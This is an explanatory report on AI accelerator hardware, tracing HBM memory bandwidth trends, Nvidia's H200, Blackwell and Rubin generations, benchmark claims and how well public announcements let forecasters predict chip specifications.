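The last column is close to zero after 2016 partly because Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted their trend to many of the same chips. Still, the steps are remarkably even for a sequence with three changes of memory generation. Before 2024, someone who had accepted in 2016 that the flagship trend was now an HBM trend would never have been surprised by as much as a year.

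Some of the growth came from adding memory stacks. The V100 had four and the A100 had five, which accounts for a factor of 1.25 out of the total of 2.1. The H100 kept five stacks, and all of its gain came from faster pins.

Users benefited from that gain, at least in the simplest case. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) modelled Llama 2 answering a single user on one to eight GPUs, and its predicted times were within 13% of those Nvidia reported. It attributed the H100's improvement over the A100 largely to the memory.

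### The H200 as a natural experiment

A new accelerator usually changes compute and memory together, so it is hard to tell how much the memory contributed. With the H200, however, Nvidia left the H100's compute unchanged and attached newer memory with 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity, as Patel and Singh describe.

In the March 2024 round of MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests, Nvidia reported that the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 28% faster than the H100 when both drew 700 watts. Nvidia also submitted an H200 with special cooling that drew 1,000 watts and ran 43% to 45% faster than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* credited the gain of about 45% largely to memory, but over a third of that gain depended on the extra power.

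The power result also suggests that memory was no longer limiting the H200, since an extra 300 watts should otherwise have made little difference. Nvidia concluded that the Llama run had become compute-bound, so even faster memory would probably have added very little.

We can use Amdahl's law from the first section to calculate the share of the H100's running time that was memory-bound, given a measured speed-up and a bandwidth ratio of 1.43. This assumes that bandwidth caused all of the speed-up.

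| Workload | H200's speed relative to the H100 | Implied memory-bound share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B, inference | up to 1.28 | 72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, inference | 1.13 | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 1.14 | 41% |
| Graph neural network, training | 1.47 | more than 100% |

The Mixtral figure comes from Nvidia's August 2024 submission, and the two training figures come from its June submission. Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral.

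The graph network, a type of model that learns from connections between items, gained more than the formula's maximum, even for work that is entirely memory-bound. Bandwidth therefore can't explain the whole gain, and the extra memory capacity is the most likely other cause. Capacity certainly mattered for Llama, where Nvidia says the larger memory removed the need to split the model over several GPUs and so saved communication time. The 72% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of time that bandwidth was the limit.

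More memory capacity can produce a sharper jump than more bandwidth. A 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 71 on an H200. If each 4,000-token conversation needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache, as in the earlier Llama 3 example, the number of conversations that fit rises from 7 to 54. Total memory grew by only 76%, but the model's weights had filled 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. A forecaster could have calculated this from the specification sheet if they knew which model people would want to run.

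The fine-tuning result is a weak guide to large-scale training because it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of an existing model, and ran on a single server with eight GPUs. Nvidia published only H100 results for GPT-3 pretraining, the MLPerf task closest to what AI companies do when they build a new model. The theory predicts a small gain for pretraining because it is compute-bound.

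It is also easy to compare the wrong pair of products. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) compared an H100 with an H200 NVL but warned that the two were not matched devices. The NVL version of the H200 draws less power and has a lower peak arithmetic rate than the H100 in that comparison.

Software changed the results by more than the new memory did. In about six months, improvements to Nvidia's inference library made the H100 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast on GPT-J, an older and smaller language model. Over the next five months, software raised the H100's Llama score by 5% and the H200's by 14% in the test where requests arrive one by one. Both chips gained 12% when all requests were available from the start.

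### The Hybrid Memory Cube

In 2013, HBM had a rival that looked at least as promising, the Hybrid Memory Cube. Its DRAM dies sat on top of a logic die, as in HBM, but the stack communicated over a small number of very fast serial links, so it could sit on an ordinary circuit board without an interposer. The American manufacturer Micron developed it and in 2011 founded a consortium with Samsung to promote it. The consortium published its first specification in April 2013, six months before JEDEC's HBM standard. That September, Micron shipped samples with 160 GB/s of bandwidth per cube, more than a first-generation HBM stack would deliver.

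Few products used Micron's Hybrid Memory Cube. Fujitsu put it in a supercomputer, and Intel used a related design in its Xeon Phi processors. In 2018 Micron dropped the technology in favour of HBM and faster graphics memory.

A forecaster in late 2013 would have found that the Hybrid Memory Cube had a specification, working samples and the backing of large companies, but no commitment from a major GPU maker. Nvidia chose HBM in March 2014. Samsung and SK Hynix both made HBM2, and together they controlled well over half of the world's DRAM output, according to Shilov. The cube, by contrast, depended mostly on Micron.

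It was safer to predict that GPUs would get some form of stacked memory than to predict which one. Predicting the wrong type would have mattered a lot to an investor in Micron but much less to someone forecasting bandwidth, since four of Micron's 2013 memory cubes would have supplied 640 GB/s, not far below the P100 GPU's 720 GB/s.

### Rising prices

HBM has become more expensive, although memory usually gets cheaper. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. From 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4, an ordinary type of server memory, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. If both trends continued, HBM's bandwidth would become about 50% more expensive relative to DDR4's every year. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 figure is presumably a forecast. Prices of all kinds of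 memory surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging in the long term.

Much of the cost comes from stacking. The vertical connections take up space on every die, and Patel and colleagues calculate that an SK Hynix DDR4 die holds 85% more data per square millimetre than the company's HBM3. Each added layer also needs another bond, which can fail and ruin the whole stack. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of stacks with eight DRAM layers will work, and about 89% of those with twelve. Real losses grow faster than this because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over many.

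A buyer's memory cost per package is the package's capacity multiplied by the price per gigabyte. If HBM capacity rises 76%, as it did in the H200, and the price per gigabyte rises 35%, the memory costs 2.4 times as much.

### What the public knew beforehand

The move to stacked memory was visible years ahead. JEDEC's *3D-ICs* dates its committee's work on stacked DRAM to June 2008, and O'Connor dates the start of work on HBM to 2010. In April 2013, Semiconductor Digest's *IFTLE 145 GPU Roadmap, IEEE 3DIC back in SF; ConFab 2013 Pkging* reported that Nvidia was aiming for 1 TB/s from stacked memory in a future GPU family called Volta, but Nvidia gave no date. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GPU Roadmap; Announces Volta Family For Beyond 2014* noted that the two preceding families, Kepler and Maxwell, had each slipped by a year.

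In March 2014 Nvidia moved stacked memory forward to a new family, Pascal, due in 2016. Smith (2014), in *NVIDIA Updates GPU Roadmap; Unveils Pascal Architecture For 2016*, noticed that the 1 TB/s target from 2013 was gone and suspected that cost was the reason. Three months later, O'Connor gave a talk with a range of 512 GB/s to 1 TB/s for a possible GPU with four stacks. The Pascal P100, also with four stacks, arrived on schedule with 720 GB/s. Volta followed in 2017 with 900 GB/s, 10% below the 2013 target.

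By mid-2014, a reader of the trade press could easily have made a more accurate forecast than the trend line gave. The trend-line forecast was about 440 GB/s, which was below the bottom of O'Connor's range.

JEDEC's later standards gave forecasters much less warning. The first HBM standard appeared two and a half years before the P100, but the HBM2 standard appeared only three months before the P100, in the same month that Samsung announced mass production. When JEDEC approved 2.4 Gb/s in December 2018, Samsung and SK Hynix already had chips that ran at that speed, as AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance* noted.

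Memory makers' announcements became a better signal than the published standards. Samsung revealed its HBM2E stack in March 2019, ten months before the updated standard and about a year before volume production. PC Perspective's *JEDEC Reveals HBM3 Specifications* (2022) noted that the HBM3 figures matched what SK Hynix had shown the year before. EE Times' *HBM Innovation Outpaces Standards Development* (2025) reported that a new HBM generation now arrives every two to two and a half years, compared with four to five years for earlier kinds of memory, and that GPU makers release new products every year.

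Forecasters can use these announcements to predict a particular chip's memory bandwidth. Multiplying the number of stacks by the standard's top bandwidth per stack gives a ceiling. Nvidia's P100 reached 70% of that ceiling, the V100 88% and the A100 93%, for an average of 84%. Applying that average to five stacks of HBM3 predicts 3.4 TB/s for the H100, which had 3.35 TB/s. The forecaster would have needed to know the number of stacks, but SK Hynix had made the bandwidth of each one public in 2021.

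## Blackwell: two dies in one package and 72 packages in one rack

From 2017 to 2023, every new flagship Nvidia data-centre GPU had a single logic die of about the same size. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists 815 square millimetres for the V100's generation, 826 for the A100's and 814 for the H100's. In March 2024, Nvidia announced Blackwell, which put two such dies in one package and connected 72 packages in a rack over one fast network. The second die roughly doubled what a package could do. Connecting the packages produced a much larger gain, but only for certain models at certain speeds.

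### The reticle limit and yield

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at once. This reticle limit, named after the mask that holds the die's pattern, is why Nvidia's dies had stopped growing. Chiplets can together exceed this limit because the manufacturer prints each one separately.

Chiplets can also reduce waste. If defects fall at random on a wafer and any defect ruins a die, the share of dies that work is

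Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, against 67% of 400-square-millimetre dies. To get 800 square millimetres of working logic, a manufacturer would use up about 1,780 square millimetres of wafer with the large die and 1,190 with two small ones. This saving depends on testing the small dies before joining them, since two untested ones would both work only 45% of the time.

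Blackwell's second die makes the chip larger but doesn't improve yield, because each die is about as large as the H100's and the formula gives the same 45%. Real yields are higher because manufacturers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. Joining the dies adds a risk, since a mistake at that stage can waste two good dies and the memory around them.

Better transistors couldn't have supplied the gain in 2024. The Next Platform reported at launch that Nvidia had been unable to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so Blackwell uses a refined version of the H100's 4-nanometre process. Over longer periods, transistors have contributed far more than packaging. An analyst in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* (2025) estimates that moving from TSMC's 28-nanometre process to its new A16 process raises computing power per reticle-sized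 area about 80-fold, and that advanced packaging multiplies that gain by four.

### From the H100 to the B200

The B200 is the version of Blackwell for ordinary eight-GPU servers. Its gain over the H100 splits up as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor | What it raises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the silicon area | 2.0 | Peak arithmetic |
| More arithmetic per unit of area | 1.14 | Peak arithmetic |
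| 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 2.0 | Peak arithmetic, if the model tolerates it |
| Eight memory stacks instead of five | 1.6 | Memory bandwidth |
| Faster stacks | 1.5 | Memory bandwidth |

Patel and Nishball (2024) give the 14% figure in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* and call it "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture". Tirumala and Wong instead attribute the overall gain to each core doing twice as many 16-bit operations per clock cycle, with the rest coming from more cores and a higher clock speed. Nvidia used most of the extra silicon to make the cores bigger, so a forecaster who multiplied "twice the area" by "twice the work per core" would count the same doubling twice.

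From the H100 to the B200, memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 to 8 TB/s, a factor of 2.4, and 16-bit arithmetic rose by a factor of 2.3. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth therefore hardly changed, and the number of operations per byte needed to reach the peak 16-bit rate went from about 295 to about 281.

Number formats can make the gain look much larger. Nvidia's slides list 20 PFLOP/s (20,000 TFLOP/s) for the fastest version of Blackwell, about 20 times the H100's dense 16-bit rate. The hardware accounts for a factor of 2.5 at equal precision, shorter numbers add a factor of four, and the remaining factor of two applies only to matrices with the special pattern of zeros. The 4-bit format seems usable for inference. In Nvidia's test, a 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU in both 16-bit and 4-bit form. But Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) can also store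 weights in 4 bits and convert them for 8-bit arithmetic, so the saving in memory traffic isn't unique to Blackwell.

Nvidia planned several versions of the chip with different power limits, which shows how much of the gain came from extra electricity.

| Version | Power (watts) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | Relative to the H100 | Per unit of silicon area | Per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
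| H100 | 700 | 989 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B100 | 700 | 1,750 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.59 |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2,500 | 2.53 | 1.26 | 1.47 |

The B100, the version of Blackwell that runs at the H100's 700 watts, does less computation per square millimetre of silicon than the H100. It is still the most energy-efficient version of Blackwell, probably because spreading the same power over twice the silicon lets the cores run at a slower, more efficient speed.

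The gain per dollar is harder to measure because prices changed. Epoch AI estimates that at 2025 prices, a GB200 delivered about 1.75 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100. The GB200 of late 2024 delivered 2.15 times as much per dollar as the H100 of early 2023, when the H100 cost more. That gain took about 1.75 years, slightly less than the 1.9 years it would have taken at Epoch AI's average growth rate for 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance had been nearly flat until mid-2024, so Blackwell mostly caught up with the trend, which partly reflects Blackwell's own sales.

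The B200's memory bandwidth is 3.0 years ahead of the trend projected from the H100, which came two years earlier, if bandwidth doubles every four years. It is 1.4 years ahead at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's top chips. The B200's 16-bit arithmetic rate is only about nine months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, which doubles every 2.3 years. Comparing the B200's 4-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate increases that lead to 3.0 years, but the new format accounts for all of the increase.

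### Seventy-two GPUs on one network

The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. Its internal network, NVLink, lets every GPU send data to any other at 900 gigabytes per second. In the B200 and Hopper servers, NVLink connects only eight GPUs, and traffic between servers must use Ethernet or a similar network. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the network between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, one-eighteenth as much.

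Very large mixture-of-experts models need this kind of network. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. Each of its main layers has one expert that processes every token and 256 others, eight of which process any given token. Each of the other 256 therefore processes, on average, one in 32 of the tokens in a batch. Arithmetic and memory balance on an H100 at roughly 150 tokens per expert, so an operator would need almost 5,000 users in the batch to reach that balance.

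Engineers deal with this through wide expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over many GPUs and sends each token to wherever its experts are. With 4-bit weights, the model fills about 335 gigabytes. If eight GPUs hold one copy, each reads 42 gigabytes per step, which takes 5.2 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. If 32 GPUs hold it, each reads 10.5 gigabytes in 1.3 milliseconds. When each user gets 100 tokens per second, a step lasts 10 milliseconds, so the larger group has 8.7 milliseconds left to read the users' caches and the smaller one has 4.8. At 25 tokens per second, a step lasts 40 milliseconds, and the larger group has only about 11% more time for the caches.

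The drawback of this method is that the GPUs have to communicate often. At every expert layer, they send tokens to the experts and collect the results, so one pass through DeepSeek R1 involves about 120 exchanges among all the GPUs in the group. NVLink is fast enough for most of this communication to overlap with the computation, but Ethernet isn't.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* isolates the effect of the rack. Both systems in this May 2026 test had Blackwell GPUs, used 4-bit numbers and handled prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens.

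| Tokens per second per user | GB200 NVL72's throughput per GPU relative to the B200 | Tokens per dollar relative to the B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 75 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 175 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| 250 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The rack's advantage is greatest at intermediate speeds. At slow speeds, the batches are so large that reading the weights takes up little of each step. At very high speeds, there are so few users that eight GPUs can handle the work, and delays matter more than network bandwidth.

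A forecaster could have anticipated the idea of directly connecting many chips in one rack, though perhaps not when it would arrive. Patel and Nishball point out that Google had been shipping water-cooled racks with 64 directly connected TPUs since 2018.

### The thirtyfold claim

At the launch, Nvidia claimed that the new rack would run large models up to 30 times as fast as Hopper. According to the fine print in Tirumala and Wong's slides, that claim applied only to a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, given prompts of 32,768 tokens and running at 20 tokens per second per user. The figure was a projection of throughput per GPU. For the much smaller GPT-3, which isn't a mixture of experts, the projected gain on the same slide was sixfold.

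Patel and Nishball explained in April 2024 how Nvidia had reached such a large number. In its chart, Nvidia compared the GB200 using 4-bit numbers with the older H200 using 8-bit numbers. It also split each layer of the model across 64 H200s, "the worst possible parallelism scheme" for that chip, because the GPUs then had to exchange partial results over the slow network between servers. Blackwell has 1.67 times the H200's memory bandwidth, and 4-bit weights halve the bytes to read. Together, these changes make memory-bound work about 3.3 times faster, so the remaining factor of nine had to come from the network and the choice of comparison. Patel and Nishball thought the scenario was realistic but unrepresentative of the market.

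### What independent tests found

*InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1 at 30 tokens per second per user in October 2025. The GB200 rack, using 4-bit numbers, produced about eight times as many tokens per megawatt as a single H200 server using 8-bit numbers. The benchmark suite, later renamed InferenceX, showed much larger ratios in 2026. All the results below are also for DeepSeek R1.

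| GB200 NVL72 compared with | Precision (GB200 / older chip) | Tokens per second per user | Throughput per GPU relative to the older chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, February 2026 | 4-bit / 8-bit | 75 | 55 |
| H100, February 2026 | 4-bit / 8-bit | 116 | 98 |
| H100, later in 2026 | 8-bit / 8-bit | 54 | 11 |
| H100, later in 2026 | 8-bit / 8-bit | 77 | 26 |
| H100, later in 2026 | 8-bit / 8-bit | 100 | 32 |
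| H200, later in 2026 | 8-bit / 8-bit | 65 | 5.7 |
| H200, later in 2026 | 8-bit / 8-bit | 99 | 6.4 |

The February figures come from *InferenceX v2*, in which Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) concluded that Nvidia had promised too little in 2024. That conclusion is too strong, because the ratios of 55 and 98 apply to a different model and at roughly four to six times the speed in Nvidia's claim. At 40 tokens per second, they found 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar, which works out to roughly 15 times as many per GPU. Even 40 tokens per second is twice the speed in the claim, and the rack's lead over Hopper generally shrinks at lower speeds.

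At about 100 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 149 tokens per second per GPU on the H100 and 746 on the H200. The two chips have the same arithmetic units, and the H200 has only 43% more bandwidth. The most likely reason for the fivefold gap is memory capacity. DeepSeek R1's 8-bit weights take up 671 gigabytes, but a server with eight H100s has only 640, so the model has to run across the slow network between servers. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes. Much of Blackwell's 32-fold lead over the H100 therefore comes from the model being slightly too big for one H100 server.

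These ratios are also less exact than they look. SemiAnalysis warns that when a system uses separate GPUs for prefill and decode, the benchmark divides some results by the number of prefill or decode GPUs rather than the total.

The gains per dollar are smaller because the GB200 costs more to own, at $1.86 an hour against $1.17 for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* reports that, with 8-bit numbers, the GB200 produces 16 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 77 tokens per second per user and 20 times as many at 100.

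Models that fit on fewer chips gain less. For OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B with 4-bit weights, Chen and colleagues found that an eight-GPU B200 server delivered about three times as many tokens per megawatt as an H100 server, rising to seven times at 180 tokens per second per user. The gain was also smaller in MLPerf's test of Llama 3.1 405B, in which every token uses all the weights. In the "Interactive" version of that test, which requires fast responses, each GPU in a GB200 rack was nearly 50% faster than one in a B200 server, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. Part of this gain came from software, because only the rack ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs.

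Specifications can be a poor guide to measured performance, as with Blackwell Ultra, the next version of the chip. It has 1.5 times Blackwell's peak 4-bit rate but the same 8-bit rate and memory bandwidth. On DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues measured up to 1.5 times Blackwell's throughput with 8-bit numbers but only 1.1 times with 4-bit numbers, the reverse of the pattern in the specifications. They suspected immature software. Blackwell Ultra's larger memory may also have helped in the 8-bit runs, since 8-bit weights leave less room for users' caches.

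### Gains that arrived after launch

Blackwell buyers immediately got 2.3 to 2.5 times the arithmetic throughput at equal precision, 2.4 times the bandwidth and, in the rack, a network for 72 GPUs. Engineers then needed more than a year to write software that used the network well. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues found that a single B200 server ran DeepSeek R1 more cheaply than the rack at speeds above 90 tokens per second per user. By May 2026, SemiAnalysis found the rack cheaper at speeds up to about 200. The two tests used prompts of different lengths, so software may not explain the whole change.

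In tests by Patel and colleagues, the B200's throughput on DeepSeek R1 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while the H200's single-server result didn't change. So Blackwell's measured lead over Hopper grew without any new hardware.

Other software gains helped both old and new chips. With multi-token prediction, a model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, which saves reads of the weights. In one 4-bit test of DeepSeek R1, it cut the cost of a million tokens from 25 cents to 6 cents. A forecaster who compared a 2026 Blackwell result using this method with an older Hopper result without it would credit the hardware with a software gain that Hopper could also get.

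### Training

NVIDIA claimed a fourfold training speed-up over the H100. The GB200's peak rate is only 2.5 times as high at equal precision, so a fourfold gain requires either lower-precision numbers or a large rise in the share of the peak rate that training uses. If that share had been 35% on the H100, it would have to reach 56% on the GB200 at the same precision.

New hardware usually starts out using a lower share of its peak rate. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. The share of the peak 16-bit rate that they used rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, more than a year after the H100's release. If the GB200 had started at 34% when the H100 was at 54%, its effective training capacity would have been 850 TFLOP/s, 1.6 times the H100's 534. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 also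 cost 1.6 times as much to own, so an early buyer would then have gained no training capacity per dollar.

The rack took even longer to become useful for the largest training jobs. As of August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large-scale training run on it. The copper connections between its GPUs were still unreliable, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults. Nvidia had also recommended keeping at least one of the rack's 18 compute trays in reserve, which cuts its usable capacity by about 6%.

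### The 2024 delay

Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a new version of TSMC's packaging process. The older version's silicon interposer becomes too brittle above about 3.5 times the reticle area, so CoWoS-L replaces it with an organic layer containing small silicon bridges. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) explained that these materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package, and that the bridges between the two logic dies must be placed very precisely.

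The public learned of a problem about four and a half months after the announcement. On 3 August 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report by The Information that cited two unnamed people. Patel and colleagues published their account the next day, but on 22 July they had already told subscribers to their data service about lower volumes. They had heard rumours that Nvidia was redesigning the bridges and the top wiring layers of the GPU, and they expected the delay to affect volumes more than the date of the first shipments.

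Later that month Nvidia said it had changed a GPU mask to improve yield and would start volume production in the fourth quarter. Some observers concluded from this that there had never been a design flaw. But in October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the design had worked but a flaw had kept yields low, and called the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault", according to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*.

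The delay was short. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $7.7 billion on GB200s in the last quarter of 2024 and $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2025, when spending on the H100 and H200 fell to $8.7 billion. CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* had reported that SemiAnalysis expected GB200 shipments to begin only in 2025, so Nvidia's August guidance was more accurate.

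In March 2024, forecasters could get the correct bandwidth, number of dies and rack size from Nvidia's announcement. They could also have allowed for a delay of a few months, because the packaging process was new and Nvidia planned to make more than a million chips a quarter with it. Predicting which products Nvidia would keep was harder, even for specialists who knew about the fault. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to replace the B200 in most eight-GPU servers with a single-die chip that had half the memory bandwidth, but fourteen months later Chen and colleagues were benchmarking eight-GPU servers with the two-die B200.

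## Rubin and HBM4: a specification that kept changing

The memory bandwidth Nvidia announced for Blackwell in March 2024 was correct, but its figure for the next generation, Rubin, changed three times in about nineteen months. A forecaster who relied on the first Rubin figure would have expected a third less bandwidth than buyers of the flagship rack got. Rubin is Nvidia's first GPU with HBM4, the generation of high-bandwidth memory that doubled the data pins per stack to 2,048.

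### Four figures for one chip

Nvidia previewed Rubin at its GTC conference in March 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* lists two full-sized logic dies, 288 GB of HBM4, 50 PFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic and 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure rose to 20.5 TB/s in September 2025 and to 22 TB/s at the CES trade show in January 2026. Nvidia lowered it to 19.2 TB/s in late October 2026, when the first racks were already running at cloud companies.

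Rubin's eight stacks have 16,384 data pins in total, so each bandwidth figure implies a speed per pin. JEDEC's HBM4 standard, published in April 2025, has a top speed of 8 Gb/s per pin.

| Date of the figure | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Gb/s per pin | Relative to the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 13 | 6.3 | 0.79 |
| September 2025 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| January 2026 | 22 | 10.7 | 1.34 |
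| October 2026 | 19.2 | 9.4 | 1.17 |

The first figure implies that in March 2025 Nvidia was planning slower pins than the B200's, which run at about 7.8 Gb/s. The whole gain in bandwidth came from having twice as many pins. Anyone who divided the bandwidth by the number of pins had a reason to expect an upward revision, although running twice as many pins at full speed in one package is harder.

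The forecasting rule that worked for the H100, 84% of the standard's maximum bandwidth, fails for Rubin. It gives 13.8 TB/s, which is close to Nvidia's original plan but 28% below the final figure. The B200 had already departed from the rule, with pins that ran 22% faster than the 6.4 Gb/s of the last standard before HBM4. A forecaster who assumed the same excess for Rubin would have predicted 20 TB/s, very close to the final figure, but one earlier case is weak evidence for a rule.

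### Why the target moved

The increase came mainly from competition. AMD had announced 19.6 TB/s for its rival accelerator, the MI455X. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reported that Nvidia asked its memory suppliers for much faster pins to catch up. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%*, Nvidia first wanted 9 Gb/s per pin, then 10 to 11 Gb/s.

Nvidia's eight memory stacks give it a narrower connection than AMD's, as Zuhair, a reporter at the hardware site Wccftech, points out. Twelve stacks at 6.4 Gb/s per pin would produce AMD's bandwidth figure exactly. AMD could therefore stay well within the standard, while Nvidia had settled on eight stacks and could gain bandwidth only by speeding up the pins. TweakTown credits AMD's bandwidth to the twelve layers in each stack, and Zuhair also mentions them, but layers add only capacity.

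A pin's speed depends partly on the base die, the layer at the bottom of each stack that holds the interface circuits, and each memory maker builds its own version. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues wrote that suppliers were having trouble meeting Nvidia's requirements and that the first shipments would probably deliver closer to 20 TB/s. They considered the American supplier Micron "effectively out of the picture" for Rubin. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* also gave an estimate of 20 TB/s.

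The higher target may also have delayed HBM4. 3DTested relayed a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that HBM4 wouldn't reach volume production before the end of March 2026, and named Nvidia's raised requirements as one possible cause. Nvidia denied any delay.

TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) reported that, after the October change, Nvidia told Wccftech the earlier numbers had been preliminary targets and the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production. Nvidia didn't name a cause in that statement, so the explanation about suppliers comes from analysts and the trade press. It is still fairly convincing, because Chu and colleagues made their prediction eight months earlier and missed by only 4%. Nvidia ended up 2% below the AMD figure it had set out to beat.

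Nvidia gave another clue at the Hot Chips conference in August, two months before the specification changed. Its slide, which ServeTheHome reproduced, showed a 100-megawatt data centre with totals of 2 million PFLOP/s of 4-bit inference and 800,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth. At 50 PFLOP/s per GPU, the first total implies 40,000 GPUs, so the second implies 20 TB/s for each. At 22 TB/s each, the total would have been 880,000 TB/s. Nvidia rounds such totals coarsely, but the slide fitted 20 TB/s better than 22 TB/s.

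The cut in memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s matters less to users than the headlines suggested. A job that spends 60% of its time waiting for memory would take about 9% longer. Nvidia also lowered NVLink's speed from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU.

Nvidia cut the specifications of the eight-GPU server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, more than those of the rack. The server's total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU, and PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that its memory fell from 2.3 to 2 TB. Seven working stacks per GPU instead of eight would explain both changes. Seven stacks of 36 GB make 252 GB per GPU, or 2.02 TB across the server, and the pins would run at 9.1 Gb/s, nearly the same speed as in the rack. If that guess is right, Nvidia found a use for packages with one bad stack. Either way, Rubin now has two bandwidth figures,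 so a forecaster has to check which product a source refers to.

### What stayed the same

The rest of the March 2025 preview was largely accurate. Rubin has two logic dies and 288 GB of memory, the same capacity as the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip of 2025. Nvidia still lists its performance at 50 PFLOP/s. The chip arrived in the second half of 2026, as planned. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported sales from the chip's first quarter on the market.

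Announcements of "full production" were a much worse guide to the date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* reported one in January 2026. In July, NVIDIA wrote that the system was "ramping into full production", and in late October it confirmed full production again.

The 50 PFLOP/s figure is also a sparse specification, and the dense rate is 35 PFLOP/s. In February, Chu and colleagues thought the extra speed came from skipping values that were already zero, and they noted that many engineers doubted this would work well. By July, Ibarra and colleagues had found in Nvidia's documentation that the method was cruder, with the chip keeping two of every four intermediate values and setting the others to zero. Nvidia had published no data on how this affects accuracy, so 35 PFLOP/s is the safer number for a forecast.

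| Per GPU | GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 192 | 288 | 1.5 |
| Dense 4-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic (PFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| NVLink, both directions (TB/s) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 1,200 | 2,300 | 1.9 |

Bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4 because there are twice as many pins, each running 1.2 times as fast. Chu and colleagues attribute the gain in 4-bit arithmetic to 40% more cores, a 25% higher clock speed and arithmetic units twice as wide. The wider units help only with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so 16-bit arithmetic improved much less.

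Rubin shifts the balance between arithmetic and memory in opposite directions for 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a program needs about 210 operations per byte read from memory to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy, down from about 310 on the GB200. With 4-bit numbers, it needs about 1,800, up from 1,250. A company that serves its models in 4-bit form will find Rubin more memory-bound than Blackwell, despite its much higher bandwidth.

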